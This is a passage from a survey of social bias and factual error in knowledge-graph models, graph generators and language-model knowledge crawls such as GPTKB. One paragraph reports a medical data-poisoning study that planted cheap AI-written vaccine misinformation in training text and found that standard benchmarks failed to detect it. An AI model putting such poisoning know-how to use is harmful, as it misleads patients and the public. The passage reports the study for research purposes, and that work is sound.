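Link predictors can also pick up stereotypes from text. In *Pre-training and Diagnosing Knowledge Base Completion Models*, Kocijan, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2024) tested link predictors pre-trained on facts extracted from Wikipedia's text. The predictions often matched gender stereotypes, even when the models had received evidence to the contrary. Avoiding biased word embeddings did not prevent this.

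*Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (Das, Karnam and colleagues, 2025) tests predictions about people from 21 countries and regions. Its procedure, AuditLP, hides the occupations of half the people in each occupation, keeping the ratio of men to women the same. It then trains embeddings on the rest of the graph and uses a classifier to predict whether a given person has a given occupation. The team ran AuditLP with four embedding methods and compared recall and false alarms.

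On average, the gaps between men and women were modest. With TransE, the classifier identified 90 percent of the men who had an occupation and 86 percent of the women. With DistMult the figures were 84 and 83 percent, and with CompGCN, a neural network for graphs, the two figures were equal. The newest method, GeKC, had the widest gap, at 90 and 81 percent. False alarms were about equally common for both genders. Results for individual occupations varied more. In France, Germany and Spain, for example, engineer, doctor and professor counted as male-biased, while film actor was neutral in countries such as Argentina and Brazil. Some of these results may be noise, because an occupation needed only two men and two women to be included.

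Das, Karnam and colleagues also grouped the regions by how many occupations fell into each category, and they report that the groups separate the Global North from the Global South. The amount of data may be a simpler explanation, because regions with more occupations have higher counts. Two of the four methods put New Zealand, a rich country with a small population, in the same group as Nigeria and Egypt, and one put Brazil with the United States and Germany.

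### Removing gender from embeddings

Fisher and colleagues reported in 2020 that they could often still predict a person's gender after deleting the gender triples before training, because other relations correlate with gender. They therefore kept these triples and added a penalty to training. The penalty grows as a person's scores for "male" and "female" diverge, so training moves the person's embedding towards a point where the two scores are equal. They did the same for religion, ethnicity and nationality. A weight controls how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

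Some predictions depend on these attributes for good reason. Nationality helps to predict which languages a person speaks, and religion helps to predict whether someone is a nun. Fisher and colleagues listed the predictions for which the model may add the missing information back as a separate vector. The list for religion did not include predicting that someone is a banker.

They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a right answer in second place counts as 0.5. To check how much gender information remained in the finished embeddings, they trained a separate neural network to predict gender from them. FB15K is a small extract from Freebase.

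| | FB15K: accuracy | FB15K: gender predicted correctly | Wikidata: accuracy | Wikidata: gender predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TransE | 0.680 | 99.0% | 0.493 | 99.8% |
| With the penalty and approved additions | 0.679 | 76.7% | 0.495 | 97.9% |
| Always guessing the more common gender | n/a | 76.7% | n/a | 77.7% |

On FB15K, the method removed all the information about gender that the network could use, with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the approved additions, accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.671. An earlier method, which passes finished embeddings through filter networks, reduced accuracy to 0.426 and made training take about eight times as long.

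On Wikidata, the network could still predict gender almost perfectly. The penalty had narrowed the gap between the two scores in the model's simple scoring function, but a more powerful program could find gender elsewhere in the embedding. Fisher and colleagues think a larger weight would help, but they did not rerun the experiment because of the computation required. Their accuracy figure for Wikidata therefore does not show how much removing gender would reduce accuracy.

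The accuracy figures also average over all kinds of facts, so the loss for occupations could be larger than they show. In the invented graph, a program without access to gender would predict "engineer" for everyone, since 40 of the 100 people are engineers, and would be right 40 times instead of 44. It would treat men and women alike, but it would never identify a nurse.

Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, found that accuracy and equal treatment conflict more in knowledge graphs than in the other graphs tested. The models classified people, for example as politicians or non-politicians, a task related to link prediction but simpler. More accurate models tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlations between accuracy and gap size were at least 0.65 in graphs from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, and at most 0.62 in six social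 and synthetic graphs.

Some methods meant to reduce the gaps increased them. On Wikidata, an ordinary network predicted "politician" for men and women at rates 2 percentage points apart. A fairness method called FairSIN widened the gap to 21 points while raising accuracy from 67 to 73 percent. About 67 percent of the labeled people were politicians, so calling everyone a politician would match the ordinary network's accuracy. That network's gap was probably small because it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

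### Bias along longer paths

Methods like Fisher and colleagues' change the embeddings of people. In *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs*, Chuang, Lai and colleagues (2022) object that bias can survive these changes along paths of several links. In the invented graph, no triple connects "engineer" directly to "male", but 36 paths lead from "engineer" through a person to "male", and only 4 lead to "female". Graph neural networks such as CompGCN are especially prone to picking up this indirect bias, because each layer mixes information from an entity's neighbors into its embedding. After two layers, the embedding of "engineer" contains information about the gender of engineers.

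Chuang and colleagues tested the objection on a Freebase extract by measuring how differently occupations relate to "male" and "female". Ordinary TransE had a demographic parity gap of 0.021. Two debiasing methods that focus on people reduced it to 0.005 and 0.011, so such methods do affect longer paths, although some bias remained. However, the second method, which uses an adversarial penalty, increased the equal opportunity gap from 0.015 to 0.042.

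Chuang and colleagues then added a penalty aimed at the paths themselves. In CompGCN, it cut the demographic parity gap from 0.034 to 0.0003 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.034 to 0.008, without reducing accuracy. The benefit was smaller in a graph of basketball players, where the concern was a link between nationality and salary: the demographic parity gap fell by about half and the equal opportunity gap by about a quarter.

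Research on other kinds of graphs also suggests that debiasing results may not carry over between graphs. *k-hop Fairness* (2026) reports that bias was strongest between direct neighbors in every network it presents, but that a network of political blogs also had significant bias at a distance of four links. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) found that a graph's structure affects the fairness of link prediction even when the tendency of similar people to link to each other is held constant. None of the methods it tested, including those designed to be fair, was robust to these differences in structure.

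## How graph generators learn constraints that nobody wrote

Link predictors predict one missing link at a time, whereas ARK, a graph model that Thanapalasingam and colleagues published in February 2026, generates all the triples of a small graph in one run. It has to learn from examples how the triples fit together.

### Generating a graph token by token

ARK represents a graph as a sequence of tokens, like a sentence. Its vocabulary has one token for each entity and relation in the dataset, plus a few markers. A sequence opens with a start marker, lists the head, relation and tail of each triple in turn, and closes with an end marker. Suppose each person in the invented graph of 100 people becomes a small graph, with the placeholder "person" instead of a name. The sequence for a male engineer is then "start, person, gender, male, person, occupation, engineer, end".

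The triples in a graph have no natural order, so the training program shuffles them. Otherwise the model could learn patterns that exist only in the order. For example, one of the datasets consists of routes between cities. If the triples were always listed in route order, the model would only have to learn that each triple starts where the last one ended.

The network that processes the sequence is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It has a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the tokens so far. For each new token it computes a candidate state and blends it with the old one:

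new state = (1 − *z*) × old state + *z* × candidate

The gate *z* has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the list. Where *z* is close to 0, the network keeps the old number almost unchanged, so information such as "male" can last until the network predicts an occupation. A final step converts the state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

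*L* = −Σ log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens)

Each term is small if the network gave a high probability to the token that came next. The formula contains nothing about types, dates or fairness.

In the invented graph, 45 percent of the men are engineers, and each of the other eleven occupations accounts for 5 percent. If the network predicts these percentages for men, its average loss on the occupation token is 2.90 bits. If it instead gives "engineer" 20 percent, the rate among women, and divides the rest equally among the other eleven, the average loss rises to 3.12 bits. The loss is lowest when the predictions match the frequencies in the data, so training pushes the network to reproduce the skew.

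To generate a new graph, ARK begins with the start marker, samples the next token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it draws the end marker or reaches a maximum length. A program then cuts the sequence into triples and discards any incomplete one. On the city routes, networks with fewer than 16 numbers in the hidden state produced almost no valid graphs, but most graphs from networks with at least 64 were valid, so the network doesn't have to be large. Adding layers made little difference.

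SAIL, a variant of ARK, adds a latent code, a list of numbers that describes the graph as a whole. During training, an encoder turns each graph into a range of possible codes, and the GRU receives one of them at every step while it reproduces the graph. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. After training, SAIL can turn a random code from that curve into a new graph, or encode part of a graph and complete it. SAIL's codes for films formed clusters by genre, although nobody had trained it to group them this way. Codes between those of two films also produced valid graphs, but some combined actors and genres in unlikely ways.

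### What the validity scores measure

*IntelliGraphs* (Thanapalasingam, van Krieken and colleagues, 2023) introduced five datasets of small graphs, each with hand-written rules that define a valid graph. Three are artificial, and the two whose names begin with "wd" come from Wikidata. The generator never receives the rules, but a separate program uses them to check its output. The table summarizes the main rules and gives the share of generated graphs that satisfied them.

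| Dataset | Main rules | ARK | SAIL | Best embedding baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| syn-paths | Three trips between Dutch cities form one route without branches or loops | 99.95% | 92.50% | 0.71% |
| syn-types | Languages belong to countries, cities belong to countries, and "same type as" joins two things of one type | 89.22% | 100% | 0.21% |
| syn-tipr | An academic has a name, a role and a period, and the period starts before it ends | 100% | 98.45% | 0% |
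| wd-movies | A film has a director, an actor and a genre; directors and actors are people; every link starts from the film | 99.24% | 99.47% | 0% |
| wd-articles | An article has at least one author; author numbers have no gaps; names, subjects and citations are in the right places | 97.24% | 99.13% | 0% |

The embedding baselines adapt TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, which score triples separately. They first draw entities according to how often each occurs, without checking whether the entities belong together, and then decide on each possible link between them. Between 76 and 100 percent of the resulting graphs were empty. In the 2023 experiments, Thanapalasingam and colleagues also gave these baselines the right entities, leaving only the links to predict. Even then, at most 10 percent of the routes were valid, and less than 2 percent of the graphs in any other dataset. *PROVCREATOR* (2025),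 which describes an earlier generator, also reports beating the baselines by a large margin. Because the baselines are easy to beat, ARK's own scores of 89 to 100 percent are better evidence that it has learned the rules.

These scores don't show how varied the graphs are. The novelty score compares each graph with the training and validation data, but not with the other generated graphs. A generator that produced the same new route 10,000 times could score 100 percent for both validity and novelty.

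SAIL's perfect score on syn-types may partly reflect such repetition. Its latent code carried only about 0.2 bits of information on that dataset, so it could not have influenced the output much. SAIL also chooses tokens by beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence instead of drawing at random. The 10,000 random codes in the test may therefore have produced only a few different graphs. ARK draws tokens at random, but it needed 59.6 bits to encode the average test graph in syn-types, compared with 36.0 for a baseline that treats all configurations as equally likely. It must have given many valid graphs a very low probability.

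### Valid graphs that are false or skewed

Some of the training graphs are deliberately valid but false. In syn-types, Paris can be part of Norway and Greeks can speak Dutch, because the dataset tests only whether a model learns types.

The film graphs come from real records, but their rules do not check whether a graph is true either. A placeholder stands for the film, so a graph means only that some film exists with this director, cast and genre. One of the real graphs describes a comedy that Albert Brooks directed, with Kathryn Harrold, Bruno Kirby and Brooks in the cast. If a generator made Tim Burton the director instead, the graph would be false but would pass every check, because Burton is also a person.

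The novelty scores suggest that many generated films are false. The training and validation sets contain 77 percent of the films in the benchmark. If ARK's graphs were accurate records of the benchmark's films, about three-quarters of them should match a film in these two sets. None did, so ARK scored 100 percent for novelty. For a generator of facts, a perfect novelty score is at least as much a reason for concern as a sign of success. Some of ARK's graphs may still be true, since a graph that lists only part of a real film's cast counts as new.

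Bias escapes the checks for a similar reason. In the training data, every director is a person, so training pushes the probability of a director that is not a person towards zero. If every Western in the data had a male director, training would do the same to the probability of a Western with a female director. The first regularity follows from what a director is and the second from who got to direct Westerns, but the model learns both in the same way, and the validity checker tests only the first.

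The film graphs do not record gender, so a model that had learned "directors are men" would show this by giving the names of female directors a low probability. To measure this, somebody would have to look up the gender of each generated director, for instance in Wikidata, and compare the share of women with their share in the training data. Thanapalasingam and colleagues did not do this. The 2023 paper on the benchmark says that the film and article data may have inherited biases from Wikidata, but it plays down the danger, saying that the datasets are unsuitable for training models for practical use.

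A model can even get a better compression score, the third score, by learning a skew. Compression measures how high a probability the model gives to test graphs, which come from the same source as the training graphs. In the invented graph, the network that has learned the men's actual occupations needs fewer bits to encode the test graphs than the one that applies the women's rate for engineers to everyone.

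Preparing the data may also skew it. The film dataset leaves out every actor, director and genre with fewer than six films, so that the model has enough examples of the rest. If Wikidata covers a country's cinema thinly, more of that country's actors and directors will fall below the threshold. The article dataset replaces authors who appear too rarely with anonymous placeholders.

Even above the threshold, the amount of data seems to matter. When Thanapalasingam and colleagues fixed Tim Burton as the director and let the model complete the graph, it added Helena Bonham Carter and Christopher Lee, who often worked with him. With Wes Anderson, the result did not resemble his films. The researchers suspect the training data contained too few of his films. Both graphs were valid, so the score did not reflect that the model had learned much more about Burton than about Anderson.

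### How sampling can sharpen a skew

A generator that has learned the right frequencies can still produce the wrong ones, because users can adjust how it draws tokens. The most common adjustment is to the temperature *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, while at 0.5 the program squares each probability before rescaling, which favors the likely tokens.

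Among the men in the invented graph, the engineers' share is 0.45, which squares to 0.2025, and the squared shares of the eleven other occupations add up to 0.0275. The share of engineers after squaring is therefore 0.2025 / 0.23, or 88 percent. The table shows the effect on the whole graph if the generator draws each person's gender first. Drawing the occupation first gives slightly different figures.

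| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers among men | 45% | 88% |
| Engineers among women | 20% | 18% |
| Nurses among men | 5% | 1% |
| Nurses among women | 40% | 73% |
| Women among all people | 20% | 6% |
| Men among engineers | 90% | 99% |

The gap between men and women in engineering grows from 25 to 70 percentage points, although the network and its training data are the same. All these graphs would still satisfy a rule that each person has one gender and one occupation.

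Lowering the temperature suppresses rare combinations, whether they are impossible or merely uncommon. If the network gave a 5 percent probability to a man having "Paris" as his occupation, squaring would cut it to about 1 percent, just as it does for male nurses. A user who lowers the temperature to improve validity may therefore worsen the skew.

ARK can also exclude improbable tokens through top-k sampling, which keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, or top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. If *k* is 5, men in the invented graph can have only the five most probable occupations. The share who are engineers rises to 69 percent, and the other seven occupations disappear for men.

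Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, measured how sampling affects the gender of characters in stories about 60 occupations. They mainly studied diffusion language models, which start with a masked text and fill it in over several steps. They compared the model's probability that a character would be a woman with the share of stories in which the character was a woman. They tested the model LLaDA with a sampler that chose which positions to fill without regard to the words it had drawn for them. In this test, the amplification fell roughly in proportion to 1/*T* as the temperature *T* rose, which is what the formula predicts.

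LLaDA's default sampler amplified the majority at every temperature tested, because it first keeps the most probable words and redraws the others. The model gave a 66 percent probability to a manager being a woman, but only 21 percent of the stories had a female manager. ARK doesn't redraw tokens, so this second effect does not apply to it.

Qwen2.5, which generates from left to right as ARK does, changed much less. The share of women was 79 percent when sampling at a temperature of 1 and 82 percent when always choosing the most probable token. These are overall figures and could combine increases in some occupations with decreases in others.

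The available evidence on graph generators comes from networks with one kind of link, such as social networks. *FairWire* (Kose and Shen, 2024) found that a diffusion model for generating graphs amplified the tendency of links to connect members of the same social group. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) reports that such models often inherit and amplify similar biases, and *FAROS* (2025) describes the fairness of these models as underexplored. These findings don't show that ARK amplifies bias, but they make its designers' concern plausible.

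The remedies in these papers aim to make links independent of group membership. Kose and Shen add a training penalty that pushes the ratio of each group's internal to external links towards the ratio of members to non-members. For a group of 20 people among 100, the target would be 20 internal links for every 80 external ones. FAROS changes the sensitive attributes of some nodes partway through generation.

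This makes sense for an artificial social network, where the links don't record real relationships. It is harder to justify in a knowledge graph about real people, because making occupation independent of gender would mean giving some people jobs they never had.

### Generators with built-in rules

Designers can make it impossible for a generator to break a rule, rather than relying on it to learn the rule. In *How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models*, Loconte, Peharz and colleagues (2023) do this with probabilistic circuits, networks of sums and products that can efficiently add up the probabilities of all possible triples. They convert the scores of models such as ComplEx into probabilities, for instance by squaring the scores. They then multiply each probability by 1 if the triple satisfies the written rules and by 0 if it does not, and rescale the remaining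 probabilities to sum to 1.

One example is a biomedical graph in which the relation "interacts" may only connect drugs and proteins. In predicting what the drug loxoprofen interacts with, ComplEx nevertheless ranked phosphoric acid, which is neither a drug nor a protein, above a protein. Across all test queries, between 99.7 and 99.9 percent of ComplEx's top answers obeyed such rules, depending on the size of the embeddings, which left at least 200 violations. With the rules built in, all the top answers obeyed them.

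Multiplying each triple's probability by 0 or 1 leaves the proportions among permitted triples unchanged. Suppose a model assigns a man a 36 percent probability of being an engineer, 4 percent of being a nurse and 40 percent of having another listed occupation. The remaining 20 percent goes to things that are not occupations, such as Paris. A rule that occupations must come from the list removes these, and rescaling raises "engineer" to 45 percent and "nurse" to 5 percent. Engineer is still nine times as likely as nurse.

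These circuits also generate only single triples, drawing a head, then a relation, then a tail. They can enforce types, but not a rule that involves two triples, such as a start year coming before an end year.

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, can handle larger structures. In *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025) add a correction after each step that moves the unfinished sample to the nearest point that satisfies the user's rules. They apply this method to molecules, movement paths and text, and prove that it works when the permitted points form a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Choices between separate items, such as which person directed a film, generally do not form such a set, although the method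 also did well in some tests without this guarantee.

*From topology learning to graph generation* describes similar methods for graphs. One of them, PRODIGY, adds corrections to an already trained diffusion model, so a new rule does not require retraining.

In *Neural Proposals, Symbolic Guarantees*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to propose the pieces of a molecule and how to join them, and a logical solver to assemble the pieces so that the molecule satisfies every written rule. For combinations of rules that no training example satisfied, this method produced a correct molecule in 64 to 86 percent of attempts, while purely neural generators never did. If the proposed pieces cannot satisfy all the rules, the solver can list a set of conflicting rules, so the user knows what to change.

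When the rules allow several options, the solver follows the network, which favors what is typical of the training data. In a graph of people, such a solver would therefore strictly enforce "directors are people" but still favor male directors if most directors in the training data were men.

Thanapalasingam and colleagues cite *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) as a recent breakthrough in combining logic with diffusion. In those models, a network identifies what is in an image, and a fixed program uses that to compute the answer to a question about the image. Van Krieken and colleagues leave generation under constraints to future work.

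Their work does show how a system can satisfy a rule while getting the facts wrong. Suppose an image contains two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the program reports whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gives the right answer every time. On a benchmark with this kind of ambiguity, an earlier method got 98 percent of the answers right but only 43 percent of the digits. Two versions of the new method got 99 percent of the answers right and identified 71 and 79 percent of the digits.

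A written rule could forbid some biased outputs, but no rule about one person's graph can require that half of all engineers be women. That requirement has to apply to the sampling. Che and colleagues' remedy for stories does this by drawing the character's gender from a chosen distribution before the model writes anything else. With a target of half women and half men, the results were within 1.4 percentage points of the target.

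A user could do the same with ARK, which can complete a sequence with some tokens already fixed. In the invented graph, this would produce equal numbers of women and men. But at a temperature of 1 the rates within each gender would stay the same, so men would still make up 69 percent of the engineers. To change that share, the user would also have to set how often women and men are engineers, which means writing down a rule that training had left implicit.

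## What language models believe, written out and counted

Language models, unlike ARK, learn from more text than people can check. Some of their false statements repeat falsehoods in that text. Others are guesses about facts that appear in it too rarely for the models to learn.

### Falsehoods in the training text

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models copy human falsehoods, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The models tested included GPT-3 and GPT-2. The best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This makes sense if the models learned their false answers from text, because a larger model imitates text more closely.

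Those models are now outdated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training, a later stage that adjusts how a model answers, has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. But developers can only target the misconceptions they know about, and they may never notice a false claim about an obscure person.

A small amount of false training text can affect a model's output. For a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues planted AI-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. This took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. The article describes the whole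 model as compromised, which overstates an increase of that size. More worrying, the usual medical benchmarks failed to detect the altered models, according to NYU Langone, the medical center where the team works.

The team also built a filter that compares a model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. Such a filter depends on the accuracy of its graph. If the graph wrongly listed someone as dead, as Wikidata did with Stan Lee, the filter would let the same mistake through in a model's output.

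A model can state a falsehood that its training text did not contain. *HALoGEN* (2025) traces models' false claims to their training text and checks whether it contained the correct fact, an incorrect one, or neither. The text can also contain both, as when a collection of web pages includes news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that say he was born in Kenya.

### Facts too rare to learn

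Kalai and colleagues argue that models would make errors even if their training text contained none. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but the correct date is in autumn.

They call a birthday an arbitrary fact, because no pattern in other facts reveals it. To estimate how often a model will get such facts wrong, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. So many single mentions suggest that the source has many more birthdays that the text doesn't include. By Turing's estimate, the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20 percent chance of being about somebody new.

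A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies in text like its training text. If a calibrated model generates birthday statements freely, about 20 percent of them will concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. Nearly all of these will be wrong, since each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text therefore indicates how much is missing from it, though the model may well get those facts right.

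The proof uses the model as a judge of statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and its test is an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's own error rate is at least about twice the judge's, apart from some correction terms. If the text never gave a person's birthday, the judge has no way to tell the right date from a wrong one. For arbitrary facts, the result is

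error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The bound holds with at least 99 percent probability. For birthdays, with *s* at 20 percent and *δ* at zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18 percent with 100 million examples and at least about 8 percent with a million. With 10,000 examples, it gives no guarantee.

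*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, presents an earlier version of this argument and notes that it gives no reason to expect errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as sums. Occupations are only partly systematic. A model that has not learned a particular woman's occupation can guess more accurately by using the statistics for her group, like the program that labeled every woman a nurse. If it does, a shortage of text about her leads to social bias as well as error.

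Experiments support the link between rarity and error. In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), the rate of false output rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples made the model less calibrated but in some cases halved the false output. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data.

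One-off facts can also help a model produce new knowledge. Under the 2023 argument's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model could discover almost nothing. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, assume instead that some unseen statements are plausible candidates. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. Models whose training data had a higher share of one-off facts made more correct new predictions. But a model that proposes new candidates also makes new errors. It makes one error for each discovery if half of its candidates are true, and four if a fifth are true.

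A language model does not have to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, though it would not be calibrated. They think models keep guessing after post-training because the usual tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score.

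"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each test state a confidence threshold *t*, give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would lose one point on average by answering, while one that is 95 percent sure would gain half a point.

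### Crawling a model's knowledge

Benchmarks cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. Materialization means using a program to ask a model for facts at scale and recording the statements it produces, which are treated as its "beliefs", so that people can count and check them. Asking the model directly for totals does not work, since ChatGPT gave wrong or useless answers to questions about its own knowledge.

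The best-known example is GPTKB, a series of knowledge graphs that researchers extracted from OpenAI's models. The extraction program starts with one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. It prompts the model for facts about him as triples (subject, relation, object), uses a model to pick out the named entities among the objects, and adds the new ones to a queue. It then repeats the process for each entity in the queue. World War II is one step from Bush, so the program quickly reaches topics unrelated to engineering. Afterwards, it merges relations and classes whose labels have similar meanings.

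*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined GPTKB v1.5, which contains 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities, all generated by GPT-4.1 at a cost of more than $14,000. The audit sampled 100 triples from each layer of the crawl, where a layer is all the entities the same number of steps from Bush. Using the top five search results for each triple's subject and object, another model, Llama 3.1, labeled 75 percent of the triples true and another 5.5 percent plausible.

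Ghosh and colleagues contrast this figure with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2 percent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The two figures measure different things, because in the crawl the model has to state facts without any answers to choose from.

They also report that politics had the highest error rate, at 27.3 percent, and suggest that GPT-4.1 reflects the polarized nature of political debate. The sample seems too small to support this, because 72.7 percent true, none plausible and 27.3 percent false is what 8 true and 3 false triples out of 11 would give.

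Accuracy stayed about the same as the crawl moved outwards, although fewer of the later entities were in Wikidata. This seems to conflict with the argument about rare facts. Accuracy may have held up because the crawl never prompts for a particular fact. GPT-4.1 may list only a few facts about an obscure village, but a question about the year it was founded would encourage the model to guess.

Ghosh and colleagues also checked triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not confirm. In 32 of these, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. One triple gave William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th. A type constraint would not catch this, because McKinley was a politician. In nine triples, the subject was invented, ambiguous or obscure. The other nine had relations that made little sense, probably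 because the program had merged relations that did not belong together.

The graph is also inconsistent. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse must be true, but only 16 percent of the spouse triples appeared in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to supply the missing half of 100 such pairs. It gave the right spouse 9 times, gave no answer 13 times, and made up an answer the other 78 times. Perhaps the training text mentions many of these spouses mainly in passages about their more famous partners.

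### A stronger model and different judges

GPTKB v1.5 identifies things by name, so it cannot distinguish things that share a name, such as the city of Munich and the film *Munich*. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, a new version built from the stronger GPT-5.1, which gives each entity its own identifier and a short description. The program includes the description when it prompts GPT-5.1 for facts, and uses it to decide whether a new name refers to an entity already in the graph. When Hu and colleagues identified entities by name alone, the graph listed 365 members of the eurozone. The new method reduced this to 30, while the correct number is 21.

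The resulting graph has 38.4 million triples, and 94.5 percent of a hand-checked sample were true. This is well above GPT-4.1's 75 percent, but much of the difference may come from how the triples were judged.

| Model that produced the triples | Judge | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1, fixed search query | 75% | 19.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | One of the researchers | 94.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
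| GPT-5.1 | A model with web search and the subject's description | 92.8% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Llama 4 Scout, fixed search query | 79.9% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.7, its own search queries | 76.2% | 1.7% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, its own search queries | 83.9% | 1.4% | 14.7% |

The fairest comparison, between the two Llama judges with fixed search queries, suggests an improvement of about 5 points. These two judges labeled nearly 20 percent of the triples false, while the judges that wrote their own queries labeled less than 2 percent of GPT-5.1's triples false. Many of GPT-4.1's supposed errors may therefore be facts that a simple search did not find.

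The last three judges did not receive the descriptions of the subjects. A description helps when several people share a name, but Hu and colleagues warn that it may also bias the judge, because a language model wrote it. The hand count is also uncertain, since a second researcher rechecked half of the sample of 200 and agreed on 90 of the 100 triples.

Accuracy also depends on how much a model writes. In a small preliminary test, GPT-5.1 listed a median of 47 facts per entity, and 83.5 percent of the sampled ones were true. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, was slightly more accurate at 86.5 percent, but it listed only 8 facts per entity.

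### Women, men and countries in the crawls

GPT-4.1's graph contains 1.16 women for every man among the entities with a stated gender. In Kronk's Wikidata records, the ratio was about 0.4. Ghosh and colleagues interpret the surplus of women as a sign that OpenAI deliberately reduced gender bias in training. They cannot test this because the training data are not public.

Another possible explanation is that texts mention a politician's gender more often for women than for men. The count would then exaggerate the number of women, much as Wikidata's records exaggerate the share of people who are not heterosexual. Only about 22 percent of the people in the graph have a stated gender, and Ghosh and colleagues observe that GPT-4.1 mentions personal attributes mainly when they are relevant. The graph has 3.12 female politicians for every male one, which fits this explanation because it is hard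 to believe that the training text covered three times as many female politicians as male ones. The overall ratio of women to men also depends on the label, at 1.31 among entities labeled "person" but 0.88 among those labeled "human".

Some occupations follow the traditional pattern closely. There are 39.5 female nurses for every male nurse, and 0.38 female software engineers for every male one. Women make up 97.5 percent of the nurses with a stated gender, compared with 81 percent in Wikidata. If GPT-4.1 tends to mention gender when it is unusual, male nurses should be overrepresented among them, and the skew in what the model has learned could be stronger than these figures show.

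Other ratios reflect the graph's labels more than the people it describes. The graph lists only 0.03 women per man as "actor" because it lists thousands of women as "actress". "Businesswoman" also has its own entry. The occupations with no women include "gentleman", along with "casino" and "cryptocurrency", which are not occupations.

The geographic skew is clearer. Americans make up 31.5 percent of the stated nationalities and Britons another 12.4 percent, although the two countries have about 5 percent of the world's population. Indians make up 3.6 percent and Chinese people about 1 percent, though each country has close to 18 percent of the population. The comparison with today's population is rough because the graph includes people who died long ago, but that could hardly explain gaps this large. About 32 percent of the cities in the graph are in the United States. The questions were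 in English, which may have contributed to the skew.

GPT-5.1's graph reverses the gender ratio, with about 70,000 men and 34,000 women, or 0.49 women per man. If OpenAI did train GPT-4.1 to favor women, the effect does not appear in this graph. But the crawl used a different method and covered fewer entities, so the reversal may not come from the model. The geographic skew remains, with 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China.

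### From triples to articles

Because most people who ask a language model for facts receive prose, Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three models write encyclopedia articles without access to outside sources. Their program starts by requesting an article on Vannevar Bush, with links to other subjects. It removes duplicates and links that are too general, such as "engineer", and then requests an article on each remaining subject. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini produced about a million articles this way.

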